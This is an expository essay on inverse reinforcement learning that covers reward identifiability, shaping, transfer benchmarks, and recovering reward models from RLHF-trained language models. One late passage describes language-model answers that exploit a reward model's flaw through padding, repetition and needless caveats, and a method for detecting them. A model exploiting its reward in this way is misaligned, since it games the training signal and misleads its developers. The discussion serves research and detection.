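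Heyes and Dickinson reply that an inner representation does not settle the question either. A scientist may say that a bee has a map in its head, but knowing that it is a map for the bee, and not just for the scientist, requires finding behaviour that makes sense given what the map represents. The rat also does not need a human concept of food to have a goal. Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that animals can have reasons for acting that are tied to a particular context, without having general conceptual abilities.

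More experiments can narrow down what the rat has learned about the food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments that tested whether rats press less for a sugar solution that has made them ill because they expect more illness or because it now disgusts them. If they expect illness, one bout of it after drinking the solution should be enough to reduce pressing. If the solution now disgusts them, they have to taste it again to discover this, and pressing should fall only after they do. In several experiments, only the rats that had tasted it again pressed less, which favours disgust. Rescorla, however, found a reduction without a second taste.

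Balleine and colleagues thought the discrepancy might depend on how close an action comes to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, to get sugar solution. Half the rats received an injection that made them ill straight after a sugar session, and the other half received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. In a test without sugar, the rats injected straight away performed the action nearer the reward less than the other rats did, but performed the earlier action just as much. In a second experiment, tasting the sugar again reduced the earlier action and had no effect on the later one. These tests don't show whether the rat's goal is this sugar, sweetness or food in general.

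## A reward function that fits every choice and is still wrong

A rat that presses a lever out of habit is not pursuing the food, yet a modeller can always write a reward function that reproduces its presses exactly. Rawat and Rust give a method that works for any agent, which is to reward each action by the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes it. For the mouse in the corridor, the reward is log 0.95, about −0.051, for going right and log 0.05, about −2.996, for going left. With σ at 1, the difference of about 2.94 reproduces the original probabilities.

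The recipe also works where actions have long-run consequences. With σ at 1, a softmax planner values a state at the logarithm of the sum of exp(*Q*) over the available actions. Suppose that every future state is worth zero. Then each *Q* is the log-probability of an action, so each exp(*Q*) is that action's probability. These probabilities add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so every state is indeed worth zero and the agent has no reason to look ahead. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that many IRL methods tacitly assume a short-sighted agent of this kind.

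That calculation doesn't depend on the dynamics, so the log-probability reward predicts that the agent will keep its old action probabilities in every state, even after its actions start to have different effects. That prediction would have been roughly right for the heavily trained rats when pressing began to delay their sugar solution, but wrong for the less trained ones, although the recipe fits both groups' training data perfectly.

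### A family of rewards with one policy

The log-probability reward belongs to a large family. Take the agent's true reward *r*, choose any function *h* that gives each state a number, and define a new reward:

*r*ₕ(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *b*·E[*h*(*s*′)] − *h*(*s*)

Here *s*′ is the next state, E is the average over the states the action might lead to, and *b* is the discount factor, the weight given to reward one step later relative to reward now. The new reward leads to the same policy for any *h*.

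All but one of the added terms cancel. Moving from the first state to the second adds *b* times *h* of the second state. The next step subtracts *h* of the second state, and because that step comes one period later, the subtraction is also multiplied by *b*. Every later pair cancels in the same way, leaving only −*h* of the first state. The agent is already in that state when it chooses, so this amount is the same for all its options. A perfect planner therefore ranks its options as before. A softmax planner's odds also stay the same, because they depend only on differences between *Q* values, and every *Q* in a state has shifted by the same amount.

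Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999 in work on reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to help a program learn. The same problem arises in economics. Rawat and Rust credit Hotz and Miller (1993), Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with showing that choices cannot determine preferences without further assumptions. The log-probability reward is the case where *h*(*s*) is the true value of being in state *s*, so the formula subtracts all the reward the agent could expect from that state onward.

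Cao and colleagues prove that, for a softmax planner and a reward that depends only on state and action, this family contains every reward that fits. In a grid of 100 squares with four moves from each, a reward function has 400 numbers. The policy has only 300 independent numbers, since the four probabilities in each square must add up to 1. Even unlimited data would therefore leave 100 numbers free, one value of *h* for each square.

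If the agent is a perfect planner, even more reward functions fit its behaviour, because its choices show which action is best but not by how much. A reward of 1 for whatever the agent did and 0 for anything else fits. So does a reward of zero everywhere, because then no choice could be a mistake.

### Two rooms

An agent can enter a room on the left or a room on the right, and it stays forever in the one it enters. The room on the left is empty and earns it nothing. The discount factor is 0.9. The true reward is 1 for entering the room on the right and 0 afterwards. A rival reward is −8 for entering that room, then 1 for every later step in it. Those later rewards are worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 at the time of entry, so the rival's total is −8 + 9 = 1. Going right is therefore worth 1 under both rewards.

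| | On entering | Each step inside | Worth of going right | Worth if the room empties after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rival reward | −8 | 1 | −8 + 9 = 1 | −8 + 0.9 = −7.1 |

Going left is always worth 0. With σ at 1, both rewards predict that the agent goes right 73% of the time, so no number of visits can distinguish them. But they describe quite different agents, like one person who wants to have joined a club but doesn't care about going, and another who hates the joining fee but enjoys every evening there.

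Now suppose the right room moves its occupant to the empty room after one step. Under the true reward, going right is still worth 1, and the agent still goes right 73% of the time. Under the rival reward, going right would be worth −7.1, and the agent would go left about 1,200 times for each time it went right. Economists estimate preferences to forecast behaviour after changes like this one, as with the Danish car tax, but here preferences that fit the original choices perfectly give the wrong forecast.

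The reversal depends on how the modeller writes the rival reward. In the table, the agent earns 1 for a step in the right room wherever that step leads. Ng, Harada and Russell instead attached the extra amounts to the move from one state to the next. The rival reward sets *h* to −10 in the right room and 0 elsewhere. In their version, a move from the right room to the empty one therefore earns 0.9 × 0 − (−10) = 10. Going right is then worth −8 + 0.9 × 10 = 1 again, and the two rewards still agree. Their version of shaping preserves the best policy under any dynamics. But no agent in the original data left the right room, so the data cannot show whether the agent's goal includes the 10 for leaving.

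### Getting one answer by assumption

Modellers often add an assumption that leaves only one reward function that fits the choices. According to Rawat and Rust, economists usually treat the reward for one action in each state as known. There are then exactly as many unknown rewards as independent choice probabilities, so the economist can solve for all the rewards.

In the two-room example, an economist who assumes that going left and staying in either room all earn 0 will infer the true reward from the choices. Another economist, who assumes that staying in the right room earns 1, will infer the rival reward. Both models fit the choices perfectly, so neither economist can use the data to show that the other is wrong. Sometimes there is a good reason for the assumption. In a study of people who read serial fiction in instalments, Lee and colleagues (2026) assumed that giving up the serial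 earns zero reward, which is plausible because a reader who stops neither pays nor reads any more.

We could instead assume that reward depends only on where the agent is, not on what it does there. A step in the right room must then earn 1/9 more than a step in the empty one, because 9 × 1/9 = 1. This is the only reward function that fits under that assumption, apart from constants that do not affect the choice, but it is wrong because the agent is actually rewarded for entering the room. If the right room empties after one step, going right is worth only 0.1 under this reward function, so the model predicts that the agent will go right 52% of the time instead of the actual 73%.

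### What different kinds of data leave open

Choices are not the only evidence about a goal. A researcher can also show someone two paths and ask which is better. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what each kind of data would leave undetermined if there were an unlimited amount of it. They let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state. Some of their results are:

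| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions of a perfect planner | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Full policy of a softmax planner | Shaping by any *h*, and how an action's average reward is split among its possible next states |
| Noisy comparisons of whole paths from a starting state | Shaping by any *h* that is equal at all starting states, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
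| Noisy comparisons of path segments of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of path segments | Rewards for impossible steps, and the scale of all rewards; in some environments, everything except their order and which are zero |

In the two rooms, comparing whole paths would not distinguish the true reward from the rival, because both give a total of 1 to the path that starts by going right and 0 to the path that starts by going left. Comparing segments would distinguish them, because an agent with the true reward is indifferent between one step in the right room and nothing, while an agent with the rival reward prefers the step.

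Noisy comparisons can reveal more than error-free ones. An error-free answer shows only which segment is better. If people make mistakes according to the softmax rule, they make more of them when two segments are close in value, so the error rate measures the size of the difference. This depends heavily on the rule being right, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, and other kinds of error might not reveal the size of the difference at all.

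The second row's remark about averages matters when the environment changes. If an action leads to either of two rooms with equal chance, a softmax planner behaves the same whether it earns 1 in both rooms or 2 in one and 0 in the other. The reward for a step that never happens can be any number without changing the planner's behavior. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward that fits the old policy perfectly can imply any average payoff wherever the new dynamics differ from the old. The missing refund is an example, since the data are consistent with a reward of 10, 0 or −1,000 for an exit from the right room.

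That strong result holds only if reward can depend on the next state. If reward depends only on the current state and action, it can't vary across next states while keeping the same average. Some shaping usually remains possible, and all of it does when each action has only one possible outcome, as in the two rooms.

### Watching the agent under other dynamics

When several reward functions agree in one environment, an obvious remedy is to watch the agent in others. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) ask how much an experimenter could learn by choosing those environments. They ignore differences between reward functions that could never affect behaviour, such as adding a constant to every reward or measuring in cents instead of dollars.

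Their example is an agent in a grid that always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, *y*, and pass through *y* whenever a shortest path allows. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. In one layout, the agent's route reveals that *y* is rewarding. In another, *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* at most 4, and the agent goes to *y*, which gives information about the rewards' relative sizes.

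Amin and Singh then imagine an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent stay or switch to the partner state. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar procedure finds the worst. From every other state, the agent then chooses between staying and a gamble that sends it permanently to the best or the worst state. By adjusting the odds, the experimenter finds the gamble that the agent considers as good as staying, which gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states, about 21 experiments would be enough to find every reward to within 1% of the scale.

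These experiments require that each one reveal what the agent would do in every state, that the agent plan perfectly for each new set of dynamics, and that its reward depend only on the state. Amin and Singh call unlimited control over the environment unrealistic, so they also study an experimenter who can only build walls. At each step, their method picks the maze that is guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions, and they prove that it needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy. They tested the approach on 10-by-10 grids where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged some square's reward by more than 5.

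Cao and colleagues show that observing a softmax planner's policy in two environments can be enough to identify its reward function, up to a constant added to every reward. The policy in each environment leaves one free number per state. Because the reward is the same in both environments, the observer can look for rewards that fit both policies by solving a set of linear equations, one for each combination of state and action. This identifies the reward if the dynamics of the two environments are different enough.

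The emptying room is a second environment of this kind, and it separates the true reward from the rival. But an observer could still add the same amount to the rewards for both choices at the start without changing the predictions, since the agent never returns there. That amount would matter in a third environment where a room sent the agent back to the start.

A difference in patience, like a difference in dynamics, can distinguish the true reward from the rival. With a discount factor of 0.5, the rival's stream of future rewards is worth only 1, so going right is worth −7 under the rival but still 1 under the true reward. The observer would need two agents who want the same thing and differ only in patience, and would have to know both discount factors. A known deadline may also help, because an agent with one step left would go right under the true reward and left under the rival.

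*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that one agent could provide the evidence instead of several if its environment changed over time, its reward stayed the same and it adapted to each change. The rats that kept pressing after the rules changed show that an agent may not adapt.

All these proofs assume that the observer knows the agent's policy exactly. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show what can go wrong when the observer has only a finite record of the agent's choices. In their example, an agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it is in the second of two states. In the first environment, its actions have no effect on which state comes next. In the second, one action has a tiny effect. The two environments technically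 meet the condition for recovering the reward, but the agent's choices are almost random in both, so the opposite reward, −1 for the second state, fits nearly as well. In a third environment, where the agent can control whether it stays in the second state, a program trained on the opposite reward does very badly on the agent's actual reward.

So a yes-or-no test of whether two environments differ isn't much use in practice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour instead measure how much they differ, and prove that a recovered reward will carry over to any dynamics if the environments are different enough and the reward fits both agents closely enough. They also prove a guarantee for a reward learned from one environment, but it covers only small changes to that environment. None of these results removes the need to know the agent's planner.

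### Forecasts that survive the ambiguity

The remaining ambiguity is a problem if the reward is meant to show what a person prefers, but it may do no harm if the reward is only used to imitate them. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) observe that a program built to imitate someone doesn't need that person's true preferences, as long as the ones it infers help it to imitate.

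Rawat and Rust report a finding by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) that some predictions about changed conditions are the same for every reward that fits the observed choices, even though the reward itself remains unknown. Kalouptsidi and colleagues describe their results as a "call for caution while leaving room for optimism".

Suppose someone pays the agent a known amount, 0.5, to go left, and the dynamics stay the same. Going right is worth 1 under both reward functions, so under both the predicted chance of going right falls from 73% to 62%. The same holds for any *h*, because the payment adds the same amount to every reward function in the family. The emptying room is different because it changes how long the agent can collect the rewards inside, which differ between the two reward functions.

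In practice, most reward-learning methods include no check on which kind of forecast they are making. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), these methods pick an arbitrary reward from those that fit, treat it as the true one, and give no estimate of how much could be lost if it is not. Lazzati and Metelli suggest choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose a program has to choose a room for the agent after the right-hand room has changed, and the two rewards in the table are the only candidates. The agent could lose as much as 7.1 if the program goes right but at most 1 if it goes left, so the program should go left, although the agent itself would rather go right.

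## Benchmarks in which the true reward is known

Researchers can write an artificial agent's reward function themselves, train the agent on it, and give an IRL method only a record of the behavior of this agent, called the *expert*. They can then check the inferred reward function against the true one, which they can't do with a rat. But whether a benchmark shows that a method found the true reward function depends on what the researchers score.

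### Imitation tests and transfer tests

Imitation is the simplest thing to score. An IRL method often learns a policy along with its reward function, so researchers run that policy in the expert's own environment and add up the true reward it earns. A total close to the expert's means that the method has reproduced the expert's behaviour, but not necessarily that it has found the right reward function, because a policy trained on any observationally equivalent reward function would earn the same total. In the two-room example, agents trained on the true reward, the rival reward or the log-probability reward would all earn an average true reward of 0.73.

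In a *transfer test*, the method learns a reward function in one environment. The researchers then change the dynamics, train a new agent from scratch on the learned reward, and score that agent by the true reward. When the right-hand room empties after one step, an agent trained on the true reward still earns 0.73, but one trained on the rival reward earns about 0.0008. Researchers normally also train an agent on the true reward in the changed environment, because the new task may be harder than the old one.

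Training a new agent on a learned reward function can expose errors in that function even when the dynamics stay the same. During learning, the reward function and the agent change in response to each other, so the reward only has to be accurate for the behaviour the agent is currently trying. A new agent tries other things, and may find behaviour that the reward function wrongly scores highly. McKinney and colleagues (2023), in *On the Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied such failures in rewards learned from comparisons of behaviour, and argued that researchers should retrain agents on learned rewards more often. *DERAIL* (Freire and colleagues, 2020) is a set of small diagnostic tasks that each test one ability, so a failure points to a particular fault, which a single score on a complicated task cannot do.

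### An ant with two legs disabled

Two widely used transfer tests come from work on *adversarial IRL*, which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2017. In one, the expert is a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, that runs forward. The researchers then disable two of its legs, so a new agent has to find a different gait. In the other, the expert moves through a small maze to a target, passing a wall on the left. The researchers then shift the wall so that the only way past is on the right.

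Adversarial IRL trains two programs against each other. An agent tries to behave like the expert, and a *discriminator* tries to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. The discriminator gives this probability that a step came from the expert:

exp(*f*) ÷ (exp(*f*) + π(*a* | *s*)), where *f* = *r*(*s*) + *b*·*h*(*s*′) − *h*(*s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. Once the agent behaves exactly like the expert, the discriminator's best output is one half, which makes exp(*f*) equal to π(*a* | *s*). *f* as a whole is then the log-probability reward, which is no use once the dynamics change. The method therefore splits *f* into a reward for the state and a shaping term that leaves behaviour unchanged. It keeps only the reward, since the shaping term is meant to absorb whatever depended on the old dynamics.

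Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran adversarial IRL on both transfer tests, along with a version in which the reward could depend on the action as well as the state. They compared both with their own method, whose shaping term is *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent can influence what happens next. The table gives average scores over five trials, and higher is better.

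| Method | Imitation, normal ant | Transfer, disabled ant | Transfer, shifted maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial IRL, state only | 271 | 176 | −8.07 |
| Adversarial IRL, state and action | 646 | 46 | −19.28 |
| Empowerment method, state and action | 641 | 348 | −7.01 |
| Agent trained on the true reward | 935 | 433 | −4.98 |

The second and third methods imitate the normal ant almost equally well, but one scores more than seven times as much as the other on the disabled ant. Someone who chose between the two versions of adversarial IRL by how well they imitate the normal ant would have chosen the one whose reward is worse in both changed environments.

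The state-only version was also wrong, because the ant's true reward includes a penalty for using a lot of force, which a reward that depends only on the state cannot represent. Qureshi and colleagues report that agents trained on the state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over. The assumption that reward depends only on the state also gave a wrong answer in the two rooms.

Later methods improved on these results without closing the gap. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, adjusted a state-only reward until the agent trained on it visited states about as often as the expert did. They also ran the plainer retraining test, with the dynamics unchanged. New agents trained on their rewards earned between 82% and 102% of the expert's total on four simulated robots. On one of the four, the half-cheetah, adversarial IRL's own agent had earned 19% of the expert's total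 and a new agent trained on its reward earned −3%. (They could not get adversarial IRL to imitate well on any of the robots, even after a lot of tuning, so its reward had little chance there.)

On the disabled ant, an agent trained on the true reward scored 316. Agents trained on learned rewards scored 141 with Ni and colleagues' method, 130 with adversarial IRL, and 146 with maximum-entropy IRL, an older method. A policy copied from the normal ant, with no reward function, scored −30. All three learned rewards therefore led to much better scores than copying, but less than half the score from the true reward.

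*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) includes a more extreme case. IQ-Learn, an imitation method, learns the long-run value of each action and then derives a reward from those values. Its creators reported that it earned 98% of the expert's total reward on a simulated humanoid and 74% on an ant. When Zeng and colleagues used IQ-Learn's reward to train a new agent on the disabled ant, the agent scored −1, while one trained on the true reward scored 320. They attribute this to the learned values, which depend heavily on the dynamics of the original environment and are only approximately consistent with one another.

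Their own method directly maximises predictive fit by looking for the reward function that makes the expert's actions most probable. For the transfer test they restricted it to rewards that depend only on the state, and it scored 188, about 59% of the score for the true reward. The method imitated the normal ant slightly better when the reward could also depend on actions, but they considered the restricted version the one suited to transfer. So a close fit to the expert's behaviour was useful here together with an assumption about the form of the reward that didn't come from that behaviour.

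These scores are difficult to interpret beyond that. A score of 59% may mean that the reward lacks the penalty for force, or that it captures the goal but is hard to train on. The ant also has only one kind of injury, so a reward that does well with two legs missing might do badly on ice.

### Choosing where to watch the expert

In the ant experiments, the reward is learned from an expert in a single environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested their guarantee for rewards learned from two environments on a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent off course. Their two experts had the same reward and faced equally strong winds, one from the north and the other from the east. Stronger winds made the experts' environments differ more, and the rewards learned from them worked better under a south wind, which neither expert had faced.

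Researchers usually can't collect a million demonstrations, but they may have many environments to choose from. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) examines which environments to use when demonstrations are harder to obtain than environments.

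Their expert is a softmax planner, and the learner knows exactly how noisy it is. The environments have 20 states and five actions, and each of the 100 state-action pairs has a random reward that the learner must infer. Each trial uses a set of ten environments with the same reward but different dynamics. In some sets, all ten reveal the same things about the reward. In others, they are merely similar. In *uniformly diverse* sets, a reward learned in any one environment transfers about equally poorly to the others. In *arbitrarily diverse* sets, it transfers much better between some pairs than between others.

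The learner picks one of the ten environments, watches the expert there for 100 steps, updates its estimate of the reward and picks again. In any given environment, some changes to the reward would alter the expert's behaviour a lot, some slightly and some not at all. The learner therefore keeps a running total, for each kind of change, of how much it has learned from the demonstrations. Before the next demonstration, it works out what every available environment would add to these totals and picks the one that would add most where they are low.

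To work this out, the learner needs a rough idea of the reward, because the expert's sensitivity depends on what the expert wants. Villin and colleagues therefore analysed a two-phase version that cycles through all the environments until its estimate of the reward is good enough, then starts choosing among them. They prove that from then on its worst loss in any of the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are. In an environment outside the set, there can be a second loss, from aspects of the reward that matter there but don't affect behaviour in any of the available environments. Only a better set of environments, not more demonstrations, can reduce this second loss.

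After 100 demonstrations, the researchers tested each method in 1,000 new environments. The table shows how far each method's agent fell short of the best possible policy in its worst environment, measured by the true reward and multiplied by 100. Lower figures are better.

| Method | Uniformly diverse set | Arbitrarily diverse set |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing environments from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
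| Cycling first, then choosing | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Copying behaviour from several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

IRL from one environment did worse than copying the expert from one environment, in both kinds of set. The IRL learner had 100 demonstrations, a correct model of how the expert plans and a reward function that it could re-optimise for every new environment. Since its model of the planner was correct, its poor performance came from the goal it inferred.

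With uniformly diverse sets, most of the improvement came simply from seeing several environments. Even a method that copies behaviour without inferring a reward reached a loss of 4.91 this way. Choosing the environments carefully gained little over cycling through them, and the selection rule visited them about equally often. With arbitrarily diverse sets, careful choice mattered more, cutting the loss from 19.59 to 12.63. The rule then concentrated on environments that shared a lot with the rest of the set, and on the one that shared the least.

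When all ten environments gave the same information about the reward, every method did about equally well across them, including those that only copy behavior. Finding the right reward would not improve a method's score on a benchmark made of such environments.

The two-environment guarantee relies on an angle that measures how differently two environments hide changes to the reward. This angle averaged only 0.03 radians in the uniformly diverse sets and 0.57 in the arbitrarily diverse ones, yet the rewards from the uniformly diverse sets transferred far better. Ten environments together may reveal more about the reward than any two of them do, so the angle between pairs looks like a poor guide to how well a whole set will work.

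The version that chooses from the start did best in both columns, but the guarantee applies to the two-phase version. In the arbitrarily diverse sets, a longer first phase always resulted in a larger final loss. Villin and colleagues suspect that the first phase is longer than it needs to be, since the rule tends to select unfamiliar environments early anyway.

### What an unsolvable maze reveals

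The second experiment used 49-square grid mazes. The expert started in a corner and earned reward by waiting on any of three goal squares, which were worth different amounts. The learner could choose among 100 mazes, ranging from almost empty to heavily walled, and in about a third of them the walls cut the expert off from all three goals. A learner that chose its mazes from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through them did after 100. The two-phase version took about 60 demonstrations to catch up.

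The rule often picked mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wanders evenly in all directions, so the learner can infer that all the squares the expert can reach are worth the same. Until then, the learner could not rule out that the expert also cared slightly about some corner or corridor on the way to a goal. The same test would help with the mouse. If an experimenter removed the cheese from the corridor, a mouse attached to the right-hand end would still go there.

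The test depends on the expert being noisy in the assumed way. When several routes are equally good, a softmax planner picks among them at random. A perfect planner could follow any of them, including the same one every time, and an observer might then mistake the end of that route for a goal.

The wider results have the same dependence. Villin and colleagues showed that if the expert is somewhat more or less noisy than the learner assumes, the learner recovers a reward that is too small or too large overall. Their bound on the extra loss grows with the square of the mismatch, and no number of demonstrations removes this loss. The researchers also knew the exact dynamics of every available environment and could compute the best policy in each, which is practical for environments with 20 or 49 states but much harder for a robot. In the mazes, a version that chose all its environments before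 seeing any demonstrations did worse than cycling, so an experimenter may have to use the results of each test to choose the next.

### Language models trained on a known reward

Developers often train a language model by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A researcher who has the reward model knows what the language model was trained to maximise and can check whether IRL recovers it from the answers alone.

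In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) applied IRL to language models trained to write less toxic text, and ran into the familiar problem that the answers do not single out one reward function. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, compare a model's answers before and after training. They took Llama-2-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, and used five known reward models in turn. Their method starts from a formula for what this kind of training should produce in the ideal case:

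probability after training ∝ probability before training × exp(*R*/β)

*R* is the reward for the whole answer, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. If training has made an answer much more probable, its reward must be high. The researchers train a network to assign these rewards by showing it five answers to the same prompt, one from the trained model and four from the original, and having it pick out the trained model's answer.

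This is the log-probability reward again, measured against the model's earlier behaviour. It does better here than it did in the two rooms because the method treats a whole answer as a single action. There are no later states for a shaping term to depend on, so the formula determines the reward up to a constant for each prompt. But the method assumes that training reached the ideal result. If training stopped early, the method would recover a reward that fits the half-trained model.

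The table compares each recovered reward with the true one. For the last column, the researchers retrained the original model on the recovered reward and measured how much less true reward the new model obtained than the first trained model.

| Known reward model | Rank correlation | Pairs ranked the same way | True reward lost by new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 0.06 |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 0.10 |
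| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 0.13 |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 0.16 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 0.26 |

The recovered rewards are close to the true ones but order roughly one pair of answers in seven differently. The two rankings match better for the best answers, with their top tenths overlapping by 89 to 93%. A closer match went with a smaller loss in all five cases, which suggests that the correlations measure something that matters for training.

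Two rewards can rank every pair of answers the same way and still differ. Suppose three answers are worth 1, 2 and 10, and a method recovers 1, 9 and 10, which ranks every pair correctly. If a model that starts out giving the three answers equally often is trained with β at 1, it will give the second answer about 0.03% of the time under the true reward and about 27% under the recovered one. To rule out such a difference, a researcher has to look at the sizes of the rewards or train a model on them, as Beigi and colleagues did.

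Their retraining results are good in some respects. GPT-4 preferred the new models' answers to those of the first trained models 46 to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell which were better. In a separate comparison of methods, the original model scored 2.15 on the true reward, the trained model 4.55 and the new model 4.41, so the recovered reward reproduced about 94% of the gain.

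The models' answers match less closely than this suggests. The researchers measured the distance between models' answer probabilities and describe 0.02 to 0.03 between the new and trained models as a minimal shift, but the original model was only 0.046 from the trained one. In the comparison of methods, the new model was 0.024 from the trained one, so it had closed only about half the distance. Much of what training changed evidently has little effect on the reward, so a score based on reward can't show whether a method has captured those changes.

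Direct preference optimisation, which fits no separate reward function, reproduced the trained model even better in the same comparison, with a score of 4.52 and a distance of 0.018. Beigi and colleagues expected this, and value their recovered reward because they can split it into separate features. They looked for features that were unusually active in answers known to exploit a flaw in the reward model. For a reward model that favoured long answers, they found 22, related to over-elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and padded lists. A score based on such features identified the exploiting answers better than a simple length rule (0.88 against 0.79, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The search needs perhaps 100 to 500 examples of the flaw, which limits its use against flaws that nobody has noticed.

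The new models all started from the same starting model as the first ones and were trained with the same settings. The experiment is therefore a retraining test of the kind McKinney and colleagues called for. It does not show whether the recovered rewards would work for a different starting model or for unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

Researchers also know less about the language models' goals than about those of the experts in the mazes. Villin and colleagues calculated their expert's policy from the reward, so the reward is the expert's goal by construction. Training a language model on a reward may leave it pursuing something slightly different. If a recovered reward disagrees with the training reward on one pair in seven, some of those disagreements could be mistakes by the method, and others could accurately describe what the model learned.

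## Agents whose beliefs or biases are unknown

In the benchmarks, researchers built the expert themselves and could give an IRL method an exact model of how it planned. Nobody has such a model for a person or a rat, so the observer has to infer how the agent plans as well as what its goal is. A wrong goal can then fit the behavior perfectly if it is paired with a wrong model of the agent's planning.

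Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who already knows what the agent would do in every state, so more watching can't improve the predictions. The observer still has to split this policy into a reward function and a planner. They prove that every reward function is compatible with the policy, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the observed policy whatever the reward.

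### A mouse that hates cheese

For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, three of the possible splits are:

| What the mouse wants | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Takes the move it likes best | Goes to the cheese |
| To avoid cheese | Takes the move it likes least | Goes to the cheese |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule that leads to cheese | Goes to the cheese |

In the corridor, moving the cheese distinguished a mouse that wanted cheese from one that wanted the right-hand end. It can't distinguish the three mice here, because they all follow the cheese wherever it goes. Changing the dynamics doesn't help either. Doing so distinguished the two reward functions in the two-room example only because the observer knew how the agent planned. Armstrong and Mindermann stress that uncertainty about the planner may remain no matter how many new environments the agent is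 observed in.

A program that tries to help the mouse but takes the second row to be true would keep cheese away from it, even if the mouse loves cheese. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that whatever policy a helper follows, however cautious, some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour makes the helper's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

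Experiments on rats avoid this problem by assuming that illness after eating makes food less attractive. Suppose a rat had hated its food all along and pressed the lever because it always did what it liked least. Making it ill after eating should then deepen the hatred, so it should press at least as much as before. In Adams and Dickinson's experiments, rats with an aversion to the food pressed less. This is evidence against that explanation only if the assumption holds, because such a rat would also press less if illness made the food more attractive. The assumption is plausible enough to need no defence, but it doesn't come from observing lever presses.

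### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the idea of a mouse that hates cheese and always picks the move it likes least isn't complicated, at least by the most general measure of simplicity they know. This measure, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. The idea still sounds absurd, and a scientist would normally reject it as needlessly complicated.

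If a planner and a reward function fit an agent's behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function produces the agent's policy. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. But adding a few lines to the policy's program is enough to produce a pair that fits. In one such pair, the reward is 1 for whatever action the program outputs and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the largest immediate reward. In another, the whole program is the planner and every reward is zero. These uninformative pairs are about as short as any that fit.

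Reversing a sensible split between reward and planner also takes only a minus sign on each, so the programs for "loves cheese, chooses well" and "hates cheese, chooses badly" are nearly the same length.

Two ways of splitting an agent's behaviour into goals and decision-making can be nearly equal in complexity and still differ greatly in probability. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability, a ten-bit difference gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. But which split is shorter depends on the programming language, and a language that finds the smallest number in a list as easily as the largest gives little reason to favour either. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could invent a language in which the sensible split has the shortest code, so they restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, which can briefly express the few operations their argument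 needs.

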